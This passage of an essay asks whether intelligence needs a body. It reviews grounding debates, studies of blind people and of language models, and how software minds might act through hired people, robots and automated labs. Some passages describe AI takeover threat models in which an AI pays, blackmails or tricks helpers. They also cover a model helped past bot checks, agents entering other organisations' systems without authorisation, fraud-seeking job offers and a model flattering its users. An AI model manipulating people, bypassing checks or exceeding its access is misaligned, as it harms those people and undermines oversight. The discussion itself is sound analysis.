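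Lee (2020), a computer scientist who works on robots that learn as infants do, applies the developmental claim to social understanding in *Why AI can't ever reach its full potential without a physical body*. Suppose Sally says she thinks that John likes Zoe but that he believes Zoe finds him unsuitable. To follow her, a listener must model what Sally thinks, what John thinks, and what John believes Zoe thinks. Lee argues that we understand such things because we have had similar life experiences. In his view, a sense of self begins with a viewpoint located in a body, and no designer can write one in advance. He concludes that a social AI will have to learn in a robot.

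Results on language models fit this poorly. Bakshi cites a 2025 study by Street and colleagues in which GPT-4 outperformed adults at inferences with six nested levels of belief and intention, twice as many as Sally's remark contains. He also cites a 2024 finding by Shapira and colleagues that performance fell substantially when testers reworded the problems to induce errors. The models may therefore be using a different and less robust method than people do. Still, they handle nested beliefs well in at least some conditions without having had an infancy or a viewpoint.

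### What connects a word to a thing

Stevan Harnad gave the grounding claim its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to more characters, never to the things they refer to. He argued that a computer that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position. Its output has meaning for us, but this meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes.

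If linking symbols to other symbols is not enough, some symbols must connect to things non-symbolically. Harnad proposed two kinds of representation for this. Iconic representations are analogues of the sensory input and let a creature tell two inputs apart. Categorical representations keep only the features shared by all members of a kind and let the creature identify what it is looking at. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that both kinds are still sensory and that together they ground a basic stock of symbols. All other symbols can then get their meaning by combination, so on Harnad's account most words need no sensory contact of their own, provided that some have it. In his example, someone who has learned from experience what "horse" and "stripes" mean can read that a zebra is a horse with stripes and then recognise one at first sight.

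Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad's problem concerned only symbolic AI. His solution was to join a symbolic system to a neural network that learned from the senses. Today's language models are neural networks, but text-only versions learn from words alone, so the same question applies to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these models' internal states can still be about things in the world.

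The premise most open to attack is that the system must have the contact itself. Chalmers considers a pure thinker that can also send and receive language. A pure thinker on its own could at best describe Barack Obama as the person with such-and-such characteristics. Once others tell it that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, it can arguably think about the man himself, because their use of the name traces back to him through other people's use of it. Most people have no closer contact with Obama than this. A language model could refer to water in the same way, if it can refer to anything.

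Chalmers accepts that a thinker with language but no other senses could not fully master concepts such as *red*, *painful* and *loud*, or concepts of bodily action such as walking and dancing. It might not fully master the ordinary concept of space either, though it could have a mathematical one. Such a thinker would be like Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" correctly without knowing what red looks like. Similarly, the thinker could know a great deal about how a pump is built and how it works without knowing what it is like to hold a wrench.

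In *Language writ large*, Harnad still holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints inherent in language at scale. Whether their performance amounts to understanding remains disputed. Either way, the networked mind at the pump is better placed than a text-only model, because some of its symbols change when the water changes. Such a link need not run through a body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* notes that researchers on grounded cognition include a thinker's situation, and regularities such as the downward pull of gravity, among the things that shape concepts.

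### Using the world as its own model

The practical claim owes most to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, and his paper *Intelligence without representation* (1991). AI researchers of the time typically gave a program a tidy description of a small world and asked it to reason. Brooks objected that whoever wrote the description had already done the hard part by working out what mattered in a messy scene. Like Moravec, he thought perception and movement were harder to achieve than reasoning, which would be fairly simple once they were in place. He added that a creature in constant contact with its surroundings has little need for a detailed internal model because it can look again, and that it is better to use "the world as its own model."

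Brooks therefore built complete robots in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places it could see. Each layer connected sensing directly to action, without a central map or plan. The robots moved around ordinary offices among people.

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts can only go so far. The new pumps in Dutton, which took 13 weeks to arrive, are an example of this limit. People had to plan for pumps that had not yet been built, so they had to represent something they could not observe.

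Oren Etzioni accepted Brooks's demand for complete agents in real environments but denied that the environments had to be physical. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) proposed operating systems and databases instead. His group at the University of Washington was building a "softbot", a software robot that worked in UNIX, and found that it had to plan with incomplete information and alternate between planning and acting. Brooks's robots also faced these problems. In UNIX, a file may have moved since the program last looked, and a command may fail for reasons that nobody described in advance.

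Etzioni's reply does not refute the practical claim that live feedback matters for any skill in a changing environment, but it implies that getting this feedback does not require a body. A program can get it wherever it can act and see the result. A software-only mind without a robot lacks physical skills such as gripping and balancing, but it may still know what to do with a wrench.

### Grounding without embodiment

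Ma and Narayanan (2026) distinguish grounding, which they define as giving symbols consistent meanings by tying them to things outside the symbols, from embodiment, which they define as spatial presence in the physical world. They then use five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, to identify four abilities that would satisfy all five: motivation, prediction, understanding of causality, and learning from experience.

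They argue that prediction needs neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone. Motivation needs grounding, because an agent must rank some states of its environment above others, and the statistics of symbols contain no such ranking. To understand causes, an agent must act and observe the consequences in an environment with consistent rules. To learn from experience, it must tell better results from worse. None of this requires the environment to be physical. For example, programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by trial and error in a digital world.

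The conclusion that intelligence does not require a body is better supported than the conclusion that it requires grounding. The first follows directly if an agent with all four abilities is intelligent and a software agent could have all four. To show that nothing could be intelligent without grounding, they rely on their definitions, none of which prediction alone would satisfy. Somebody who counted Chalmers's isolated theorem-prover as intelligent would reject those definitions. The two replies to the embodiment theorists therefore disagree about how much contact with the world a mind needs, though both reject the need for a body.

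Ma and Narayanan illustrate their agent by imagining a language model on the internet that has to earn a certain sum in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each line of work brings in, and does more of whatever earns the most. A cooperative human transfers money and gets the model past checks designed to keep out bots, but contributes no ideas, so the credit for the thinking belongs to the model. The example is hypothetical, though, and the task suits software unusually well.

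Their most important concession concerns physical intuition, the kind of knowledge people use to grasp an object or judge whether a stack will fall. They say that intelligence does not require it, because an agent can master a digital environment without it, and that a system could in principle learn it from images and sound. But they admit that this would be extremely inefficient compared with having a body, and that a body may be the only tractable way. The concession does little to weaken their argument about intelligence in general, but it could greatly weaken the case that a software-only mind can understand as much as a repairer, since pumps are physical objects.

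### Whether the known examples show that a body is necessary

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report that grew out of an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, proposes that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. It gives three reasons. First, the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. Second, many animals are intelligent if intelligence means adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. Third, the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of humans.

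Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it has sensors, actuators and feedback from an environment, though they add that such an agent generally has a body that interacts with the physics of its world. A software mind with a virtual body in a physics simulation could therefore meet their condition, but it has no body under Ma and Narayanan's definition. The two groups still disagree about the agent on the internet, which has inputs, outputs and feedback but no shape and no physics.

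The inference from known examples is weaker than it looks. Evolution works on organisms, and every organism has a body, whether or not it is intelligent. Let N be the hypothesis that intelligence needs a body. If N is true, every intelligence that evolution has produced will have one. If N is false, every one of them will have a body anyway, because evolution had nothing else to work with. In terms of probability:

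P(all evolved intelligences have bodies | N) / P(all evolved intelligences have bodies | not N) = 1

Every agreed example of intelligence has a body, but evolution could not have produced one without a body. We would therefore expect the same observation whether or not intelligence requires a body. By Bayes's rule, it should not change anyone's confidence in either hypothesis. Inferring that a body is necessary because every example has one would also make cells, DNA and a need for water necessary for intelligence. The octopus is an independent case of intelligence, since its large brain evolved separately from ours, but evolution could not have produced it without a body either.

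The argument also relies partly on the word "agreed". If researchers disagree about whether language models are intelligent, a list of agreed examples leaves those models out and so cannot settle the disagreement. Fellous and colleagues say that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind, but a list of animals gives no way to tell the two apart. Defining intelligence as what lets an organism survive and reproduce goes further, because it nearly makes having a body part of the definition. Bakshi, who thinks that general intelligence requires much more than current AI offers, warns against mistaking a sample of one for a definition.

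The examples prove that intelligence can arise in creatures with bodies. They would also count against software minds if decades of attempts to build capable minds without bodies had achieved nothing. So minds that lack some or all of the relevant experience provide better evidence.

### What people born blind know about colour

John Locke told of a blind man who, after long study, announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought people without sight could learn the words but never the ideas. Recent experiments suggest they lose much less than he supposed.

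In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people. They asked participants to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so if blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best. The blind participants' answers suggested that they inferred much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lives. For example, they inferred that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

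In a 2021 study by Kim, Bedny and two colleagues, blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had missed some facts about colour but still understood how an object's colour relates to the kind of thing it is. Imaging studies have also found that blind and sighted people represent knowledge about colour in the same part of the anterior temporal lobe, although blind people do not represent it in the visual cortex.

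These results count against the strong grounding claim that "red" means nothing to someone who has never seen the color. They are consistent with Chalmers's weaker view that something is missing, since a questionnaire about bananas can't test whether a person knows what yellow looks like. They have little bearing on the constitutive and developmental claims, because everyone in these studies had grown up with a body and several working senses, and could learn something about shape and texture by touch.

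### What language models recover without the senses

A text-only model lacks every human sense at once, so it allows a harsher test. Pavlick (2023) argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that if researchers can find no measurable difference between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to the question at hand.

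Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found that language models' ratings of words matched people's less well on scales about the senses and movement than on other scales. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, using the instructions given to human raters. Seven scales covered qualities such as pleasantness, excitement and size. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. The human ratings came from two databases, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500.

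For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model resembled individual people less than people resemble one another. They found no evidence of such a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. All six of those sensory and movement results came from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text. Although GPT-4 has never touched anything, it agreed with individual people about touch and hand movements more closely than they agreed with each other.

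Training on images seemed to help. The more closely a scale was related to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This relation explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across the scales, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. The newer models probably differed from the older ones in other ways too, so training on images may not explain all of the improvement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about how they move than about other things, which would give a model less to learn from.

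A later experiment changes what this gap seems to mean, because it narrowed the gap without any new sensory input. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, further trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of this kind and then tested it on 1,572 English words. The match between the model's pattern of similarities among the words and the human pattern rose from 0.192 to 0.724, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English figure to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match for movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

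A model that had merely memorised its examples would not have improved on English words after training on Dutch ones, or on movement after training on the senses. Much of the relevant structure was probably already in the model, and the training taught it to use that structure for rating words. But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on question-and-answer tasks instead, the benefit barely carried over to ratings. The ratings also came from people with bodies, so the model was learning about sensation second-hand. This indirect contact with sensation fits the broad version of the grounding claim better than the version that requires a mind to have its own senses.

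Rating tasks also help a model by telling it which aspects of a word to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) removed this help by asking 21 models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, words like *justice*. Other models sorted the answers into senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social matters, and word associations. The researchers then compared the mix of categories for each word with the mix in people's answers. The best model reached a correlation of about 0.37 with people, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. In a second experiment on 236 abstract words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did.

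When the same models rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, the best scored 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better on the ratings but not reliably better on the free lists. So the models have much of the information about how human concepts connect to feeling and movement, but do not use it unprompted as people do. This gives some support to a modest constitutive claim about people, that feelings and bodily experience play a part in how they think about abstract things. It also shows that the models handle abstract concepts differently, though not necessarily worse, because the score measures similarity to humans, not correctness or usefulness.

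None of these studies tests whether a model can work out what an object will do. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick came a little closer in 2022 with a test of directions in space. They showed language models a few small grids, written out as text, in which a word such as "left" described the position of an object, and then tested whether the models could use related words such as "right" in a similar grid. Small models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, applied both the words it had been shown and several it had not. As in Harnad's zebra example, a little contact at a few points gave meaning to the words around them, but here the contact came after the learning from text. That order matters for the developmental claim because it suggests that contact with a space can come late.

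Physical events are harder to learn about from text, but a system can also learn by watching them. In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues trained a neural network on videos of simple moving objects. Its prediction errors then rose when an object vanished or passed through another. Psychologists use such events to test whether infants expect objects to persist and to be solid. The network had no body with which to handle objects. However, it needed its input divided into separate objects, and its videos showed scenes far simpler than a pump house.

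Watching alone can leave the cause of an event uncertain, however detailed the video. If pressure falls whenever a certain valve closes, the valve may not be the cause, because an operator may be closing it in response to an earlier fault that also lowers the pressure. Choosing when to close the valve gives much better evidence. A repairer can do this by hand, and a software-only mind can do it through a controller or by asking someone at the wellhead.

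## Acting through people, robots and laboratories

A software-only mind can restore the town's water if somebody at the wellhead follows its instructions, so its physical reach depends on how easily it can find helpers and how well they do what it asks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect helpers to be easy to find. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. On the book's website, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they answer readers who doubt that a program could do much in the physical world by writing that being on a computer with an internet connection "isn't much of a limitation".

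The AI they have in mind could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask for help. With direct internet access, it could do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do. It could also control robots, although they think a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory would plausibly be enough. They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

An imprisoned boss works entirely through messages, which shows that messages can be enough. But he built his organisation while he was free, and its members know him and expect him to reward or punish them. A software mind would have to build its organisation working only from a computer. If Anyone Builds It mentions two occasions on which language models have brought people together. In one, the models planned an interactive storytelling event, and in the other, hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that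 did not exist. But people give up little by going to a free event, and neither crowd had to do anything difficult on arrival.

The claim concerns an AI far more capable than today's, so a present system's failure counts against the claim only if the cause lies with the people, robots or laboratories it acts through. A more capable AI would avoid bad prices and muddled instructions. Its intelligence would help less if a worker never arrived, a robot's fingers could not feel a bolt or a laboratory refused an order.

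### Hiring people through RentAHuman

RentAHuman, the marketplace that the JURIST commentator joined from Iran, opened in February 2026 so that software could hire people for physical jobs. Suppose the networked mind needs to read a pressure gauge that has no data link. Under the process in RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the mind would post the task, the place and the proof it wants, then choose a nearby worker after checking whether the site had verified the person's profile. The worker would go to the gauge and send a photograph. If the mind approved the photograph, the platform would release the payment held in escrow. A program can do all this through an API, a set of commands that one program accepts from another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools.

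A hired worker can make up for part of the legal standing that software lacks, as well as providing hands and eyes. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* lists jobs such as collecting packages that require identification, signing documents where a digital signature is not acceptable, setting up office hardware and walking through a building to check whether anyone occupies it. Some of these jobs require a person with a name and an identity card.

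Checking the work is harder. Workers usually submit photographic proof, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. A worker could photograph the wrong gauge or send last week's picture of the right one. The mind can ask for location data with the picture or hire a second worker to check on the first, but a second worker costs more money, and somebody could fake that report too. The mind can check some jobs through its own readings, such as by seeing the flow return after a worker opens a valve.

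It is unclear how many of the employers are AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job offers that were publicly visible on 20 February. The site assigns each poster an identifier that depends on how they connect. Based on these identifiers, 99 offers (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, 47 of them through MCP and 52 through the ordinary API. A person can write a script that uses either channel, so AI systems may not have decided to post all 99. An AI system that operated a web browser would be counted among the other 204.

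The timing of some offers suggests that no person was typing them. One MCP account, whose display names included "Claude", posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds. Other offers told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own machine, a mistake a program is more likely to make than a person. Mehta and Deshkumar also describe an MCP account that requested delivery of an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell with precise dimensions and camera holes, explaining, "I need a body." They consider the robot shell request consistent with an AI system writing on its own, though they can't rule out a human behind any of the MCP accounts.

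A later count seems to contradict theirs, but it relies on unverified labels. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, an article in the newspaper El País, reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, analysed 779 listings. Of these, 676 (87%) were labelled as posted by a human, 72 as posted by an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". YeckehZaare warns that the user or the platform sets these labels and that no one can verify them from the public data. In February the labels were nearly useless for telling agents from humans, since 300 of the 303 offers that Mehta and Deshkumar collected were marked "human", including all 99 from the programmatic channels.

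The 32.7% is a share of connection methods and the 87% is a share of labels, so neither measures how many jobs an AI system chose to post. The founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents. One of them was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying an AI had hired them. In Porto, somebody earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, without learning why. Only about half of the jobs needed a physical body.

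The platform claims far more workers than it has offers. It reported 539,000 registered workers within about two weeks of opening, when Mehta and Deshkumar found their 303 offers, although one offer can have hundreds of places. It now claims more than 787,000 profiles, but creating a profile commits a worker to little. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) relays reports that only a fraction of early users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to receive payment, and that an offer of $40 to collect a parcel in San Francisco went unfilled for days.

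Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered to work for AI agents at $5 an hour. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him, so he began applying for jobs. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He then accepted a job putting up flyers at 50 cents each and took a taxi to collect them, but his contact changed the meeting point during the ride and the flyers were not ready when he arrived. After two days he had earned nothing, and every job had turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups.

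Some of this is bad management, which a more capable mind could avoid. The lack of trust is harder to remove, because the worker can't see who is hiring or why, and the employer can't see the work. In the February study, one of the two researchers applied for a small social media job and did it, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. The researchers also found offers that sought help with fraud and impersonation, and noted that workers see only the task, not its purpose. Workers who don't know the purpose can't refuse because of it, which supports the website's point about tricking people. Not knowing also gives honest workers a reason to avoid anonymous employers.

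The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* judged at the launch that the platform, RentAHuman, was probably just a gimmick. Even if that is right, RentAHuman's troubles are weak evidence of whether a software mind could get a pump repaired. A mind with the utility's authority would use the utility's existing contractors, who would accept a purchase order by email and whose work the utility can inspect. RentAHuman is a better guide to what a mind could do without an institution behind it, which so far is to hire people for short errands at a median price of about $25.

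### Running a shop with other people's hands

Anthropic's Project Vend gave a model a longer job and reliable human help. In the spring of 2025, a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the goods, set the prices, wrote to suppliers and answered customers on the office chat system. Staff of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, stocked the fridge and baskets. They also played the wholesaler, which the model wasn't told.

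The stocking went well, but the business lost money. Customers talked Claudius into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and for a while it told people to pay into a nonexistent account. It once promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Better physical capabilities would not have prevented these errors of judgement.

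In December 2025 Anthropic described a second phase, in which it had moved the shop to newer models, given them better records of customers and costs, added an agent to act as chief executive, and opened branches in New York and London. The shops mostly stopped selling at a loss. Anthropic gave much of the credit to routine procedures, such as making the model look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, and less to the chief executive, which tended to approve lenient treatment of customers. Staff could still talk the agents into bad decisions. One model was ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law prohibits trading in onion futures. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested a version in their newsroom that winter, they persuaded it to give its stock away, and it lost more than $1,000.

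In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a physical shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by telephone and chose two. Their contracts were with Andon Labs.

The shop trials favour Yudkowsky and Soares on the main question. People did the same kind of physical work in both phases, but the model's judgement and tools improved in the second, and so did the results. However, the shop was sheltered, because Andon Labs supplied the labour whether or not the shop earned enough to pay for it, and most of the customers worked for the company that made the model.

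### Persuading people

A mind with no money and no authority would have to persuade its helpers. The best evidence on how well models persuade people is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The AI systems in the study changed people's views more than champion debaters did. In a test with real money, they were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

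The donations are better evidence of persuasion than stated opinions, because somebody can tell a researcher that they have changed their mind and then do nothing about it, whereas a donor gives something up. Even so, a donation takes a few clicks, is over at once and goes to a cause that many people already consider good. The experiments suggest that software can easily persuade people to do something that small. They leave open whether it could persuade a technician to drive to a wellhead at night, which is a bigger request, or persuade someone to do what they believe is wrong, which is a different kind of request.

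An earlier study with the same lead author, published in *Science* in December 2025, helps to explain the models' success. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about political issues. The models persuaded people mainly by presenting many factual claims, more than a person could produce in the same time. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is a problem for a software-only mind that needs the same helpers again, because people who catch it in an error may stop listening.

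If Anyone Builds It suggests that an AI could also gain influence through users' affection. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. The model had flattered its users without any plan to recruit them, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a clever AI could do if it tried. OpenAI responded to the protest by restoring the model for paying customers within days. But the users were asking for something they wanted themselves, so the episode shows that people will speak up for a model they like, not that they would work for it.

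People can also persuade a software-only mind, as Claudius's customers did. A mind that takes reports from strangers has to let those reports change its plans, so strangers can mislead it. Human managers have the same problem, but they can visit the site to check what they are told.

### Operating robots

A software-only mind doesn't have to persuade a robot, but it does need permission to operate one, usually in the form of a login. However, in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that permission will often be given freely, because AI companies may themselves put their systems in charge of fleets of robots.

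In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. If this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, still holds, a software mind that understands the pump better than the repairer might be unable to undo a rusty nut, even with a robot to control.

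Anthropic tested part of the problem in August 2025 with Project Fetch. It split eight employees with no robotics experience into two teams of four, and gave each team a four-legged robot and a day to make it fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Both teams started with the manufacturer's controller, then had to connect their own computers to the robot and read its sensors, and finally had to write a program to make the robot find and retrieve the ball on its own. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team achieved a fully autonomous fetch.

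Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and getting data from its sensors, tasks on which the other team lost hours to unreliable online instructions. This supports the view that software is what holds robots back, at least for a robot that already walks and balances on its own. People still did everything physical, including stopping the robot when a badly chosen speed and duration sent it towards the rival team's table. A beach ball is also easy to move, because a robot can push it along without gripping it.

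Controlling a robot directly would mean doing so without human programmers. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) propose presenting the robot's surroundings as a computer program. The screen shows what a camera would see, and buttons move the viewpoint or select an object. An agent that can already operate office software through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes can then use the same skills to operate this program. In November 2026 they reported the results of entering one such agent, running on Google's Gemini Flash models, in four competitions at a computer vision conference. They changed the program for each contest but not the agent's design.

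Two of the contests tested navigation. In one, the agent had to follow a description to a place in a three-dimensional scene. It stopped within three metres of the target in 87.3% of attempts and came sixth, while the best entry did so in 90.7%. In the other, it could describe what it saw to a guide, another AI model, and ask for directions. It reached the goal about 65% of the time and came third. In the remaining two contests, the agent came second at picking out the objects that a sentence described in a video, and first at marking the part of a scanned room that someone would touch to do a given task, such as the handle that opens a drawer.

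The winning system scored 25.9 out of 100 in that last contest, against 21.5 for its best rival. The measure accepts an answer only if it overlaps closely enough with the correct region, so even the winner often failed to mark the right part accurately. Specialised models inside the program also traced the outlines of objects after the agent clicked on them. None of the four contests involved a robot. The agent moved through rendered scenes, panoramas, laser scans and recorded video, where a wrong turn couldn't cause damage and the agent didn't have to physically pull a drawer handle.

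Aggarwal and Welleck came a little closer to physical work by simulating two robot arms handling a gift box. They trained a general vision-language model on 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks, with each movement written as ordinary text, and gave a model designed for robots the same training. The general model succeeded in 56% of attempts and the specialised one in 59%. The general model took about 400 milliseconds to produce an action, though each action could cover a longer stretch of movement. That is fast enough to decide where an arm should go next, but several hundred times too slow for the one-millisecond control cycles that Dai and colleagues describe.

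The contests thus weaken the perceptual part of Moravec's paradox. A model that learned to click small buttons on a screen was also good at finding drawer handles, which few people would have predicted when the best robots took hours to find a block. Aggarwal and Welleck infer that a single general model will eventually write code, use computers and control robots. They compare the remaining difficulties with precise clicking, which also seemed out of reach for computer-use agents two years earlier. But a robot hand that reaches the right place must still grip the object, a step that clicking doesn't involve.

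### Whether robots lack good brains or good hands

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's robots seem to be limited more by software than by hardware. As evidence, they point to recent progress from training robot controllers in simulation, where practice can run much faster than in a workshop. If they are right, a sufficiently capable mind could do far more with existing robots.

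Rodney Brooks, whose robots of the 1980s sensed the world directly instead of relying on an internal model of it, disagrees. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticises companies that hope to teach robots manual skill by showing them videos of people at work. He notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and that video records nothing of what they sense. He describes an experiment from the laboratory of the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in a few seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes about four times as long, although her muscles, eyes and brain work as before. Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images after decades of work on how to capture sound and pictures, and that nobody has done the same for touch.

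One way to test whether a robot is limited by its hardware or its control is to have a person operate it. If a skilled operator can do the job with the robot's own cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough and the control needs to improve. At Stanford University in 2024, Zipeng Fu, Tony Zhao and Chelsea Finn built Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two arms that end in simple pincers and have no sense of touch. With a person guiding the arms, it could sauté shrimp, wipe up spilled wine and put pans away. Better control would therefore allow existing robots to do many household jobs, as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. But the operator also contributes a lifetime of knowing how things feel, which a controller would have to get some other way. Success with a pan also doesn't show that the robot could handle a small nut behind a pump casing, where a repairer can't see and works by touch.

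Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, reports that a staffing app best known for line cooks now pays people to wear a camera while they do housework, because robots can't learn hand movements from what is already on the internet. The companies evidently think more data on movement will help, but by Brooks's argument they are buying the wrong data, since a film of somebody washing a glass shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Aggarwal and Welleck have a different objection, which is that they expect much of this footage to prove unnecessary and practice in simulation to matter more. Their view assumes that the simulation gets contact forces right.

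Humanoid robots are the hardest case. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid NEO in October 2025, it planned to have staff remotely operate the robot for chores NEO had not yet learned. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck still excluded humanoids from their method of writing movements as text, because humanoids have many more motors and each action would take longer to produce. They think humanoids need a more efficient format.

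At the town's pump, a competent mind remotely controlling a robot with pincers could plausibly press a reset button, turn a valve or photograph a gauge. Removing a worn impeller takes force, tools and the ability to feel when a thread is about to strip. Brooks's argument doesn't rule this out for a machine, since engineers can build touch sensors and a very capable mind might design better ones. But someone would still have to manufacture and fit them, so for some time the mind might get the work done sooner by calling a technician.

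### Directing an automated laboratory

Laboratories come closest to being controlled directly by a model. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, reported that the model GPT-5 had directed a long series of experiments in Ginkgo's automated laboratory, aimed at making cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this technique, scientists extract the protein-making machinery from living cells and run it in a small volume of liquid with DNA for the protein they want. The result depends on the amounts of many ingredients, whose interactions are hard to predict.

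GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures and sent the designs as data. A program then checked that the laboratory could physically carry out each one. Robots measured the liquids into plastic plates with hundreds of tiny wells and moved the plates between machines, and instruments measured how much protein each mixture had produced. The measurements went back to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next batch.

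Six rounds covered more than 36,000 different reactions on 580 plates. From the third round on, GPT-5 also had a computer, a web browser and relevant papers. By the end, the protein cost about $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698.

People had more to do than the word "autonomous" suggests. They chose the problem, built the laboratory and wrote the program that checked the designs. During the experiments, they prepared reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, improved the protocols and supervised the process. The reported gain was for one standard test protein in one cell-free system, and OpenAI acknowledged that it might not carry over to others. The 40% saving is measured against earlier published work, so it does not show how much of it came from GPT-5 and how much from the capacity to run 36,000 reactions. Running the same laboratory with a conventional search program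 would help separate the two.

The laboratory nevertheless avoided most of the problems with the other helpers. GPT-5 did not have to find workers or win their trust. Nobody had to interpret its instructions, because every design specified volumes of known liquids. An instrument measured the results, which removed the risk that a person would flatter the model or claim payment for work they had not done. In Ashby's terms, GPT-5 had a great variety of responses, and the laboratory could carry out nearly all of them.

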